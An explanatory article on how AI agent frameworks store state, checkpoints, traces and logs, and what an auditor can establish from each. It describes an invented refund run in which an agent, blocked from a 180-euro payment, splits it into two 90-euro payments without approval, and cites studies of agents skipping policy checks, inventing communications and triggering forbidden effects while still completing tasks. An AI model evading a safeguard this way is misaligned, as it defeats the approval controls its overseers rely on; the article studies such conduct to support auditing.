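# Logs and Saved State in AI Agent Frameworks: What Each Lets an Audit Establish

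## What an agent run leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that acts on what the model writes. The model alone only produces text. The software, called an agent framework, harness or scaffold, reads that text and recognises requests for actions, such as looking up an order, changing a file or sending a payment. It then carries out the action and passes the result back to the model. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both contain an agent framework.

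Companies use agents to answer customers, deploy software and move money. When an agent does something it should not have done, whoever investigates can use only the records kept by the framework and the systems around it. Some frameworks log every action, while others keep only the data they need to continue and drop or overwrite the rest. An agent can run well under either approach, and the difference may not matter until an outsider has questions about what the agent did.

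### The agent loop

The core of a framework is a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a programmer's own computer. The framework assembles a prompt, the text that the model will read, from general instructions, the list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model may respond with a message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a tool call, a structured request that the framework run a program, query a service or change a file. After a tool call, the framework executes the request, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

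*12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025), the company HumanLayer's guide to building agents, shows an agent loop in about ten lines of code. A list starts with the first event. The model picks a next step, and the program adds that step to the list, executes it, adds the result and returns to the model for another step.

The model keeps nothing between passes, so the framework has to send everything the model should take into account each time. Codex does this by resending the whole conversation. OpenAI's servers also allow a request to refer to an earlier response that they have stored, but Codex does not use this feature, partly so that customers can opt out of having OpenAI retain their data. For customers who opt out, any later record of the conversation has to come from their own side.

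The model also doesn't execute anything. A tool call is a request, which the framework can run, refuse or hold for a person to review. Dex gives the example of HumanLayer's own deployment agent, which asks to put a new frontend into production. The surrounding code passes the request to a person, who rejects it and asks whether the backend could go first. The agent then requests the backend deployment, gets approval, and returns to the frontend afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds models, describes three common arrangements for such approval gates: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews results afterwards, or the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, stops it. Because request, decision and execution are separate events, a record can contain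 one of them without the others.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the conversation so far with a shorter substitute. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary, which became the new starting point. Codex now compacts automatically, and the substitute includes an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. A person who later opens the compacted conversation cannot read that item and, unless the framework has kept the original elsewhere, has less information than the model once had.

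### State, context and records for later readers

The data in and around the loop is used to continue the run, inform the model, and inform anyone who reads about the run later. One piece of data, such as a tool's output, can serve all three purposes, which is probably why people use the terms loosely.

| Term | What it is | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State | The data a framework holds at a given moment, such as messages, variables and progress | Continuing the run |
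| Checkpoint | A copy of the state from one point in the run | Resuming the run, or rolling it back |
| Context | The text and other input for one response of the model | Informing the model |
| Action log | One entry for each action, with its arguments, result and time | Informing a later reader |
| Trace | Timed, nested records of the operations in a run | Informing a later reader, usually an engineer who is debugging or measuring performance |
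| Transcript | The sequence of what the model read and wrote, including tool calls and any visible reasoning | Informing a later reader, often one who is judging the model's behaviour |

In the ten-line version of the loop, the state and the context are the same list. They differ once a developer starts choosing what the model sees. Dex recommends doing this, arguing that agents get lost in long contexts and repeat the same failed approach. According to Dex, developers can filter out sensitive data and should consider hiding errors and failed calls once the agent has got past them. This is reasonable advice about performance, but it means that the context from late in a run may lack a failure that did occur, because the developer chose to hide it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish state from context by how long each lasts. Open files, temporary variables and half-finished plans disappear when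 the context resets or the process stops, unless the framework has saved them externally.

Checkpoints save an agent's state at intervals. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers keep agents running, describes checkpoints that capture an agent's memory, environment and intermediate results. After a fault, the system returns to a checkpoint saved before it and replays the steps from there. A checkpoint therefore has to contain enough for the run to resume, but it need not record how the run reached that point.

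An action log records events instead. Wang and colleagues print a sample from a refund system with several cooperating agents. Each entry has a time to the millisecond, the agent's name, a run identifier and a description of the event. One entry lists the customer as eligible for a refund of 1,299. The next warns that the eligibility result lacks the fields the refund step expects, and about a third of a second later the payment service rejects the request because the reason code is missing. A reader can trace the failure from cause to effect because the entries include the values. Many logs have less detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

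Traces come from web service engineering, where one request may pass through dozens of programs and an engineer wants to see which was slow or broken. For agents, Wang and colleagues want the trace to also include each step's input and output text, since a model may generate different text on every run. Nian and colleagues point out that even then, a trace shows what each step did, but the reader has to infer which earlier results the step relied on.

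The word "transcript" is less settled. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, defines it as the complete record of a test run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and treats "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms. It is useful to distinguish these terms because a trace can consist of timings and operation names, with very little of what the model read. Even a complete record may not show all of the model's reasoning in readable form. In the Codex data that Bolin prints, the reasoning appears as a short readable summary next to an encrypted block.

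Another design, the event log, uses an append-only sequence of events as the authoritative record and computes the state from it. According to AI Engineer's *harness engineering*, Anthropic's Managed Agents keep a session event log that survives outside the framework's process.

All of these records differ from the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the final state of the agent's environment. An agent may end its transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent therefore checks the outcome (a resolved ticket and a processed refund) separately from the tool calls (an identity check, a refund of at most 100, and a confirmation to the customer).

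An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that an agent run can end in the correct state even after an unsafe operation. They built 32 small tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they corrupted one decision, for instance by making the agent pick the wrong order or skip the policy check. Without any intervention, 25% of the runs ended in the correct state and 50% avoided unsafe operations. In a second condition, the agent learned at the end that it had failed and had a chance to repair the damage. This raised the share of runs that ended correctly to 99%, but the share without an unsafe operation was still 50%. About half of these runs therefore ended in the correct state even though the agent had performed an unsafe operation. The faults were artificial and the tasks small, so the proportions mean little for real deployments. But whenever a later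 correction repairs the state, only a record of the earlier action can show that it happened.

### Observability and auditability

Monitoring means watching a system's signals while it runs to notice trouble. Observability is the broader property of how well operators can tell what is happening inside a system from its outputs. According to Zhou and colleagues, people use observability records for debugging, compliance checks and incident analysis, and the framework can also use them, for example by storing the circumstances of a failed tool call so that the agent avoids the same failure next time.

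Wang and colleagues judge that current observability for agents is "still largely designed for monitoring", and they give an example of what monitoring can miss. A patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment, but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call returns a success code, so no conventional alarm goes off. A log with the two calls in order would still be enough to establish the mistake when read alongside the patient's instruction. The record is insufficient in their other example, where an expenses agent classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace contains a normal path through every step but not the grounds for the classification.

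Auditability concerns this second kind of use, in which somebody examines the evidence afterwards to reach a verdict. Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system meets it if an auditor can tell whether it followed the rules and who has to answer for any breach. Auditability makes this possible, and it means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing means reconstructing and judging the system's behaviour from that evidence. They say an auditor has to answer five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence deserves trust.

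A system can be highly observable and still fail on several of these. Nian and colleagues describe a dashboard that shows every prompt and tool name but does not show approvals, identify who made the request or protect the record against later changes. An engineer could fix many bugs with that dashboard, but an auditor could not use it to determine whether a person approved a certain payment. For a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval", Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or nobody can decide from the record. They also prove a proposition that nearly restates the definitions but matters in practice. If no relevant entry contains a field that the rule depends on, the rule stays undecidable however many entries there are.

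Run records often omit blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The run's record includes both actions, but it doesn't show that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that the agent then changed the text and got a person's approval. Without those steps, an auditor cannot distinguish a clean run from one in which the agent worked around the policy.

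### An invented refund run

In this invented run, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer requests one for a 180-euro order. Payments over 100 euros need a person's approval.

1. The agent reads the order.
2. It asks to pay 180 euros, and the framework blocks the payment.
3. It pays 90 euros.
4. It pays 90 euros again.
5. It writes to the customer.
6. It saves "refunded: 180, closed".

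Which records would show how the agent paid the 180 euros?

Developers and auditors have reason to disagree about whether the data a run needs in order to continue is also the data an outsider needs in order to judge it. One side holds that a good state already contains everything that matters. Dex has the framework store the list of steps and their results, which it can save and reload to pause and resume a run. A reading note on the guide, *humanlayer/12-factor-agents* (2026), summarises its fifth principle as merging the execution state (where the run stands) and the business state (what has happened in the task) into one thread to simplify debugging, recovery and observability. CodeSignal's programming course *Unifying Execution and Business States* teaches the same principle, using a single object that "captures everything about the agent's current situation". The database company MongoDB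 writes that when coding agents keep their progress in files under Git, the version-control system, Git "doubles as the audit trail". If that is right, a separate log would mostly be a second copy to maintain. The other side holds that auditors need a record made for them. Nian and colleagues supply most of the argument for this. They say that the evidence has to include approvals, refusals and retries, that it needs protection against alteration, and that the framework has to produce it as the agent acts, because no later analysis can add a field that nobody captured. Their own evidence is partial, since it comes from tools they built and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Dex's list would also hold much of what they ask for, if the developer never removes anything from it.

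## How frameworks use saved state in place of a log

Saved state exists to keep an agent running, and agents tend to run better and cost less when they have less to read, so developers often have good reasons to remove steps from a list like Dex's. How much of a run's history survives depends on what the framework saves, when and where it saves it, and what later overwrites or deletes it.

### One object, overwritten in place

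The simplest design is a single object with a named field for each value the run needs. When a value changes, the framework overwrites the old one. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, does this by default. A LangGraph agent is a graph of functions, called nodes, which read a shared state and return updates to it.

LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives an example with two nodes and two fields, `foo` and `bar`. The first node returns the letter "a" for both fields and the second returns "b". After the run, `foo` contains only "b", while `bar` contains both letters. The difference comes from one line of code that attaches a function called a reducer to `bar`. The reducer appends each new value to the existing list. `foo` has no reducer, so the second letter replaces the first.

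A developer makes the same choice for every field, usually without thinking about audits. In the invented refund run, a plain field for the refunded amount would go from 0 to 90 and end at 180. A list of payments would end with two entries of 90. The saved state would include the blocked request for 180 only if the developer had also created a field for refusals.

The main argument for the single object is that anyone can inspect it directly. A programmer who opens it sees the values that the next step will use, whereas the reader of a log has to work out the current state from a series of entries and may get it wrong. The object is the better source for a support worker who wants to know whether an order is closed. However, it contains only results, so "Refunded: 180" looks the same whether the agent made one payment of 180, made two payments of 90, or wrote the line without paying anything.

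### A list of past steps in smolagents

The smolagents library, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, keeps more. Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference for version 1.26.0, describes a memory object that contains the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and a list of all the agent's steps, including tasks, plans and actions. Hugging Face's *Manage your agent's memory* shows a loop of a few lines that goes through the list and prints the error from each action or, if there was none, what the agent observed.

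The library has to keep this list to run the agent, because it turns the past outputs, actions, observations and errors into messages before it calls the model. The function `get_full_steps` returns the steps together with the messages that the model received. A developer who calls it after every run and saves the result to a file gets something close to a transcript with very little work.

The developer has to write that file, though. The list belongs to an object in the running program. The library has a `save` function, but Hugging Face's list of the files it saves covers only the agent's code, tools, prompt templates and software requirements, not its memory. A `reset` function clears every step and keeps only the system prompt. A separate setting determines whether a new task continues the previous conversation or starts a new one.

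A developer can review a run by calling `agent.replay()`, which prints the list of steps in the agent's memory. It prints the list as it is at the time of the call, which may differ from what the list contained during the run.

Hugging Face's own example shows how this can happen. An agent operates a web browser and takes a screenshot at each step. Images are expensive input for a model, so Hugging Face supplies a callback, a function that the library calls at every step. The callback works as follows:

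1. It waits one second so that animations on the page can finish.
2. It goes through the memory and empties the image field of every step that is at least two steps old.
3. It takes a new screenshot and attaches it to the current step.

In a run of 20 steps, the limit in the example, the agent takes 20 screenshots, but the memory keeps only the last two. A comment in the code explains the deletion: "Remove previous screenshots from logs for lean processing". So the developer is treating the memory as a log while editing it to suit the model.

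Clearing old images is sensible for the model, which rarely needs to see a page it left ten steps ago, but an investigator may need exactly that page. Suppose the agent pressed the wrong button at step 5 because a pop-up covered the right one. The memory would still contain the action and any returned text, but not the image showing the pop-up. The developer could avoid this loss by writing each image to disk before clearing it, or by clearing images only from a copy sent to the model, but the printed example does neither.

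The same guide shows how to replace the latest step in an agent's memory and how to load another agent's steps into it. The example includes the comment "Change the memory as you please!" After the other agent's steps are loaded, the memory contains actions that this agent never took, and nothing in the example marks where they came from.

The contents of a step also vary between versions of the library. According to a post on Hugging Face, version 1.19.0 began storing the outputs of code-writing agents in the step, so anyone reading an old memory needs to know which version produced it.

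Tracing is separate from saved state, and the developer has to set it up. *Tracing Smolagents*, from the data platform company Databricks, describes how to install a tracing package from MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking AI models and applications, alongside the library and configure where the traces go. One MLflow function turns on tracing for smolagents, with the caveat that "asynchronous APIs and Tool calling are not recorded now". Tool calls are the part of a run that an investigator most needs, so a developer who relies on this tracer should run a test to check what it captures.

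### A checkpoint after each step in LangGraph

If the developer attaches a checkpointer, a component that writes to storage, LangGraph saves a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, after each super-step. A super-step is one round in which all the nodes due to run do so, possibly in parallel. Checkpoints from the same conversation or task share an identifier, called a thread.

The example with `foo` and `bar` produces four checkpoints. LangGraph saves the first before anything has happened, the second with the user's input, and one more after each of the two nodes runs. In the checkpoint after the first node, `foo` still contains "a", so the series preserves a value that `foo` no longer has in the final state. Each checkpoint also includes its creation time, a link to the previous checkpoint, the values the nodes wrote, and the names of the nodes that run next.

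LangChain offers several places to store this. One keeps the checkpoints in the program's own memory and is meant for experiments. Others use a database such as SQLite or Postgres. LangChain's Agent Server, which runs agents for their developers, sets up the storage automatically. The timing depends on a setting with three values:

| Setting | When LangGraph saves | What a crash can destroy |
|---|---|---|
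| `sync` | Before the next step starts | The step in progress |
| `async` | While the next step is running | Possibly also the checkpoint that LangGraph was still writing |
| `exit` | When the run ends, fails with an error or pauses for a person | All intermediate state since the run started or resumed |

According to LangChain, the `exit` setting gives the best performance in long runs, but a run that crashes partway can't be recovered. With this setting, an agent could make several payments before its process crashed, and the checkpoints would contain no record of them.

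Recovery from crashes is the strongest argument for saved state. If two nodes run in parallel in LangGraph and one fails, the framework has already stored the other's output, so it reruns only the failed node when the run resumes. An ordinary action log can't support this because it describes what happened but doesn't contain all the data the program needs to continue. Recovery matters more as agent runs get longer and more expensive, and a team with time to build only one kind of record could reasonably choose saved state.

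However, recovering a run requires less information than investigating one. A node adds to the state only what its developer chose to return. If a node tries a payment three times and then returns "paid", the checkpoint contains "paid" but not the three attempts. A checkpoint can also miss a payment entirely. If the process stops after the payment service accepts a payment but before the node finishes, LangGraph has no output to restore and runs the node again. Only the payment service's records, or an entry written before the call, would then show that a first payment went out.

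Tanishq1030 asked on LangChain's forum, in *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems?*, which record of an agent's decision should count as authoritative. Another user, pawel-twardziak, replied that there are two jobs and that no single record does both. Checkpoints are the authoritative record of the system's state, and the system reads them to recover. They usually lack the exact prompt, the model's name and settings, and the order in which parallel tool calls returned, which are in the trace if there is one.

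According to the same reply, LangGraph saves both the question and the answer when an agent pauses to ask a person for approval. This is a point in favour of checkpoints, because many logs omit approvals, as Nian and colleagues complain. The claim is based on one user's reading of the code and documentation, but it fits LangChain's own description, in which a person has to be able to inspect the state before the run resumes.

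LangGraph also handles corrections more carefully than smolagents does. When a developer edits the state, LangGraph creates a new checkpoint, marks it as an update in the `source` field, and leaves the original unchanged. The developer can have LangGraph treat the edit as if it came from a particular node, which affects what runs next. An investigator therefore has to check `source` before concluding that a value recorded under a node came from that node.

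In LangGraph, "replay" skips the steps before a chosen checkpoint and executes the later ones again, with new calls to the model and to outside services, whereas in smolagents it prints old steps. The model may answer differently the second time, and pawel-twardziak warns that replaying a run to debug it can charge a credit card twice. To see what happened the first time, a developer should read the thread's stored history instead.

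For tracing, LangChain directs developers to LangSmith, a separate product with its own setup guide. According to the forum reply, traces may cover only a sample of runs and can lose data under heavy load. Checkpoints and LangSmith traces are both useful records, but neither is a complete backup of the other.

### Conversation state held by the model provider

An application can also leave the history with the company that runs the model. With OpenAI's API, the application sends a new message and the identifier of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers supply the earlier conversation. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default and shows them on a dashboard page for logs, so the same data serves as state for the API and as a log for customers. The application can turn storage off by setting `store` to false. The 30-day limit does not apply to responses attached to a Conversation,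 a separate object for longer exchanges.

The application can keep the history instead. In OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a short program stores the messages in its own list and sends that list with each request. The program also leaves storage on, so the customer and OpenAI each have a copy.

It is less clear how reliably OpenAI deletes stored responses. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How long do previous messages in the previous response id last?*, one user claims that old messages were still available well after the documented limit. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily verify this, which is a problem for a customer who has to tell an investigator or regulator what still exists.

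OpenAI's newer Agents API, currently in beta, keeps the whole agent session on OpenAI's side. According to OpenAI, the application only needs to store the session's identifier. It can use the identifier to retrieve the agent's configuration and status, its saved messages and tool calls, and the outcome of each turn. If the application restarts, it can retrieve the session to see which function calls are still waiting for a result. A small team therefore gets crash recovery and a fairly detailed history without needing its own database. But a single request deletes the session from the API, although the physical deletion may take longer. After that, an investigator has to rely on whatever the application recorded elsewhere.

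OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, lets the developer choose where to keep the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sessions*, the library automatically fetches the earlier conversation before each run and puts it in front of the new input, then stores everything new, including tool calls, after the run. If it stores nothing until then, a crash mid-run could leave no trace of that run in the session.

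The default session type uses SQLite. Unless the developer supplies a file name, the database exists only in memory and disappears when the process ends. Other options store the session in a production database or on OpenAI's servers. Encrypted sessions can also expire, after ten minutes in OpenAI's sample code. *Sessions* mentions tracing only as a feature of one storage option, Dapr, so a session may not include a trace.

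OpenAI presents sessions mainly as a way to write less code, since developers no longer have to carry the history from one run to the next. Less code also means fewer mistakes, such as forgetting to include a tool's result. But sessions replace only the code that gives the model its history. If an investigator will later need to know who approved an action, someone still has to write the code that records it.

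The library also has a function, `pop_item`, that removes the latest item from the session. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for 2 + 2 and gets an answer, but meant to ask for 2 + 3. The program removes the answer and the question, then asks the corrected question. The session then has no record of the original exchange. If the removed item were a tool call that changed a customer's account, the change would remain, but the session would no longer contain the call.

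OpenAI uses abuse monitoring logs, rather than application state, to enforce its usage policies. Application state is the data that some API features keep in order to fulfil a request. The logs may include prompts, responses and the outputs of automatic classifiers, and OpenAI creates them by default for all use of the API. This makes sense because customers can switch off or delete much of the application state, and a company that wants to check its customers' conduct can't depend on a record that those customers control. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to check its own agents.

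A provider can also offer both saved state and a log. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stored as files, which the agent reads and changes with its normal tools, and advertises audit logs as well. Anthropic's engineers evidently did not think the memory files could also serve as the record of who changed them.

### Compaction and rollback

In the cases so far, a developer overwrote or removed particular items from the history. Compaction and rollback are routine operations that can remove much larger parts of it.

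The early version of Codex compacted a conversation by having the model summarize it. If a framework does this and also discards the original messages, the remaining account of the agent's early actions is a summary that the agent's own model wrote to help with the rest of the work. Such a summary might include the fact that a configuration problem was solved but omit the three commands that failed first.

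A framework can shorten what the model reads without shortening what it stores. Cloudflare's *Sessions* describes a store that keeps all the messages in a database. When the program reads the conversation for the model, the store substitutes a summary for the old messages, but a text search can still find them. The model gets the same benefit as from compaction that deletes the old messages, and the main drawback is the extra storage. It is therefore more useful to ask whether compaction changes the stored conversation than whether a framework compacts at all.

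Rollback returns an agent to an earlier state, usually after an error. If a LangGraph user resumes from an old checkpoint, the later checkpoints can stay in the thread, and a reader can see that the agent tried something else first. Whether they stay depends on the storage. Every custom checkpointer for LangGraph must be able to delete a whole thread. It may also support pruning a thread's old history and deleting the data from particular runs. The Agent Server uses these operations if they are available, and the second lets it undo a run that a newer request has displaced.

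A rollback changes only what the framework has stored. Suppose an operator returns the agent in the refund run to the state before step 3 because the split payment looks wrong. The restored state contains no payments, but the customer still has the 180 euros. If the rollback also deleted the later checkpoints, the agent's storage would contain no record that the money had been sent, and the agent might pay again.

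Pruning can also damage history that a developer meant to keep. To save space, LangChain is testing a type of field that stores only the changes at each step and recomputes the full value when needed. A checkpoint with such a field therefore depends on data stored with earlier ones. LangChain warns that if the software fails to find an earlier checkpoint, the field comes back empty with no error. An investigator could open a checkpoint from a long conversation, find no messages, and wrongly conclude that there had been none. LangChain advises developers to save the full value before pruning, or not to prune threads that use these fields for now.

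### One source or two

The remaining argument for relying on state is that a second record can disagree with the first. Databricks had this problem with agents deployed on its platform. Databricks' *Agent inference tables* describes a table of raw requests and responses and two tables that Databricks derived from it, one with readable requests and traces and one with users' feedback. The derived tables were not automatically updated when somebody changed or deleted a row in the raw table. A company could therefore delete a customer's message from one table and still have it in another, and an investigator who found the difference would have to work out which version was right.

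A single source prevents this kind of confusion, but if it contains an error, there is no other record to check it against. If the refund agent's state wrongly records that the customer received 180 euros, only a separate record, such as the payment service's, can show the mistake. A derived table can't, because it repeats any errors in the raw data. The argument is therefore a good one against keeping two copies of the same data, but not against keeping a second record from a different source.

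On December 4, 2025, Databricks stopped filling the two derived tables but kept the raw one. Customers who stay on the older version of MLflow can use views, which compute the readable form from the raw table each time they are queried, so they always match it. Designs that compute an agent's state from an append-only log use the same idea.

For everyone else, Databricks recommends the traces in MLflow 3, which combine requests, responses, intermediate steps and feedback. Databricks turns tracing on by default when a customer deploys an agent with a recent enough version. Traces arrive in under ten seconds, while the old tables took more than an hour. Each deployed agent endpoint is currently limited to 100,000 traces, which a busy customer service agent could reach.

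This is probably a better record than the old one, but the old log tables received no new entries after the cut-off date. They remained readable, and agents that were already running continued to work, so a company that missed the notice might discover the change only when it needed an entry from 2026. It would still have the raw table, if nobody had deleted entries from it.

The cloud company DigitalOcean has also changed its records. A release note last verified on June 29, 2026, lists agent tracing and conversation logs as deprecated for all agents, which normally means that customers should stop relying on them because they may be removed. DigitalOcean gives no end date and points customers to metrics and runtime logs. Metrics, such as counts and response times, can't replace a record of a conversation. Runtime logs might, depending on what the developer's program writes to them.

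Han (2025), in *[Deprecation] Dialog Manager API Logs*, announced on June 28 that Voiceflow, a platform for building chat and voice agents, would stop returning its old log traces after July 4, in favour of a newer debugging system. Han said the change would affect few users and should not alter their agents' performance.

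## What an auditor can establish from each kind of record

An auditor has to work out what the agent did from whatever records survive. More detailed records help, but part of the difficulty comes from how any program updates its state, and that part would remain even if every saved state were accurate and nobody had deleted anything.

### Many histories can end in the same state

Let s(t) be the state after step t and e(t) the event at that step, such as a payment. The framework computes each state from the previous state and the new event:

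s(t) = f(s(t−1), e(t))

The function f is the update rule, which in the refund run might be "add the amount of each payment to the total". An auditor who has the starting state, the events in order and f can compute the final state. The auditor can recover the events from the final state only if no two histories end in the same state, and few update rules guarantee that. For example, if payments come in multiples of ten euros, 131,072 sequences of payments add up to 180 euros.

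A larger state helps only if it grows with the run. A state of k bits has 2^k possible values. If any of m events can happen at each step, there are m^n possible histories of n steps, and once m^n is greater than 2^k, at least two of them must end in the same state. With ten possible events per step and a state of 100 bits, this happens by step 31. Usually two histories share a final state much sooner, because many updates overwrite something.

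The exception is a state that keeps every event unedited. If f appends each event to a list and never changes earlier items, the final state is the complete history, so two different histories can't produce the same final state. Such a state contains a log, even if the developer doesn't call it one. Dex's list of steps works this way as long as the developer removes nothing. In the smolagents screenshot example, two runs whose screenshots differed at step 5 can finish with identical memories, so the memory isn't a complete history.

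A series of checkpoints narrows down the possible histories, but not always to one. An auditor with a copy of the state after every step can compare consecutive copies and identify the event between them if every other possible event would have led to a different state. A rise in the total from 0 to 90 identifies a payment of 90. But a blocked payment, a look at the order and an email to the customer all leave the total unchanged, so an auditor can't use the totals to distinguish between them.

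Reconstructing states from a log is easier than reconstructing a log from states, but the log has to be thorough. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves that, in a formal model of cooperating agents, a replay from the same starting point can't reach a different state if every entry identifies the update and lists all of its effects. The only exception is fields that the designers have declared inessential. An entry that contains only a tool's name doesn't meet this condition.

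Experiments show that runs with different histories produce the same result often enough to matter. In *SINGED* (2026), agents could run a counterfeit that did the requested work and also triggered a forbidden effect. All 180 runs in one study produced a correct output, but 27 triggered the effect. In one case, four agents returned the same redacted file, and two had run the counterfeit even though they had seen it send an extra web request. In a larger set of 1,500 runs, agents ran the counterfeit 167 times and completed the task each time.

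Checking an agent's delivered result is worthwhile even where nobody kept a log, because the result can contain evidence of unsafe behavior. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks agents create while they work, found 4,461 unsafe runs, of which about 82% left some evidence in the result. The other 818 left none, and 810 of those completed the task. The missed runs often involved more than bad intentions, since 649 of the 810 contained evidence from the agent's use of tools, its contact with outside services or its changes to stored data.

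*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right end state by breaking the rules. It examines τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that scores agents on the final contents of a database. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the study found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the benchmark's reported successes. These violations include skipped policy checks and invented communications, so not all would concern an auditor investigating a payment.

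### The five parts of a verdict

To decide whether a record is good enough, an auditor needs to know what the verdict has to contain. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues define a verdict with five parts:

V = (action, context, compliance, responsibility, integrity)

For the refund run, the action might be the second payment of 90 euros. The context is that the framework had refused a payment of 180 euros shortly before. The compliance part states whether the payment broke a given policy. The responsibility part traces the payment from the payment tool back through the agent to the customer who made the request. The integrity part describes what protects the record from later changes.

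Each part has metrics that measure how well a record supports it. These are the main ones:

| Part of the verdict | Metric | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action coverage rate | Share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record at all |
| Action | Record fidelity | For the actions that appear, the average share of the necessary fields that the record contains |
| Context | Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows |
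| Context | Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Compliance | Structural policy decidability rate | Share of policies that the record can decide |
| Responsibility | Attribution completeness | Share of actions with a full chain from the immediate executor back to whoever started the task |
| Integrity | Integrity strength | A four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures |

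Some of the metrics come in pairs because a record can score high on one and low on the other. A log that records every tool's name but no arguments has full action coverage and almost no fidelity. Two records can both show 90% of the phases even if one is missing a single step and the other a thousand.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if every metric in this table meets a threshold set for the deployment. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, and averages can be misleading. Suppose the policy-relevant actions in the refund run are the three payment requests. A log of successful calls contains two of them, so its coverage rate is 67%. A shop with a threshold of 60% would accept this log, although the missing request is the one that reveals the problem.

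Calculating the coverage rate also requires knowing how many actions took place. A developer who tests a framework on a scripted run has that number, but an investigator usually has to find it out as part of the investigation. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with phases, since their metric can't distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that frameworks may have to mark the start and end of each phase explicitly.

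They argue that all five parts are necessary and that other candidates either reduce to these five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. The necessity follows almost directly from their definition of a verdict, and a definition that included harm to the customer would add a sixth requirement. They offer no formal proof that the list is complete, so it is probably best treated as a checklist. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) builds on the same five requirements but calls for the framework to issue a certificate for each action at the moment of decision, because an audit record assembled afterwards is a weaker basis for trust.

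*Auditable Agents* includes a proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a program can check. Such a policy is undecidable if any field it requires is missing from the records of every step that could help to decide it.

A log can contain every field an auditor needs and still not be enough, because the fields have to be recorded for the right actions. Suppose a log contains the amount but not the approval for one payment of 150 euros, and the approval but not the amount for another payment. Both fields are in the log, but an auditor can't tell whether the 150-euro payment had approval.

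Which fields are "required" can also depend on the run. Checking a rule that payments over 100 euros need approval may require both an amount and an approval field, but if every payment in a run was below 100 euros, the amounts alone show that the run complied. The proposition is therefore most useful to people who design records, since they need fields that can decide a policy for any run, while an auditor checking one run may need fewer.

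*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to claims about many actions, for example that a person approves every external email. Before reading any record, the auditor has to specify the policy, the scope, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them. The evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. Specifying these first also prevents the auditor from choosing a convenient test after seeing the evidence.

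### Three policies for the refund run

Suppose the shop in the refund example has these policies:

- **Policy A:** The total refund does not exceed the price of the order.
- **Policy B:** Every payment over 100 euros has a person's approval.
- **Policy C:** If the framework blocks an action, the agent does not pursue it by another route without approval.

An auditor could reach the following verdicts from four different records:

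| Record | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | Complied | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Checkpoints of the running total after each call | Complied | Complied | Undecidable |
| Log of successful calls | Complied | Complied | Undecidable |
| Log that includes blocked calls | Complied | Complied | Violated |

The final state contains "refunded: 180, closed". An auditor can tell from this that the agent followed policy A, because 180 does not exceed the price. The auditor can't tell whether it followed policy B, because a single payment of 180 would have needed approval, but two payments of 90 would not, and the final state would be the same in both cases.

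Checkpoints after each call record a running total of 0 after the agent reads the order, 0 after the blocked request, 90 and then 180 after the payments, and 180 after the message to the customer. No single rise exceeds 100, so no payment needed approval. This works only if the framework saves the total after every call. LangGraph saves after each super-step, so if one node made both payments, the total would jump from 0 to 180 between two checkpoints, and Policy B would again be undecidable.

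The log of successful calls lists two payments of 90 euros for the same order. An auditor might find that suspicious, but the log would look the same if the customer had returned two items at 90 euros each. That explanation is hard to defend once the log also includes refused calls, which show that the agent first requested 180 euros and the framework refused. The agent then paid the same customer the same sum in two parts without asking anyone. Splitting the payment complied with policy B but violated policy C.

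Policy C isn't structural as it stands, because a program can't check what counts as "another route". The shop could define that phrase as payments for the same order that follow a refusal, have no approval and add up to at least the refused amount. This definition covers the refund run but would miss an agent that sent the customer a 180-euro voucher. A person who read the full log would probably notice the voucher.

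*HazardAuditor* (2026), which trains a model to judge agents' runs, also relies on attempts. It labels a run unsafe if the agent made at least one unauthorised tool call or produced an unauthorised file or other output, and uses the environment's response only as supporting evidence. Many of these judgements would be impossible if a framework logged only successful calls. They don't require exact times, since HazardAuditor removes timestamps before its model reads a run. Policy C also depends only on the order of the entries.

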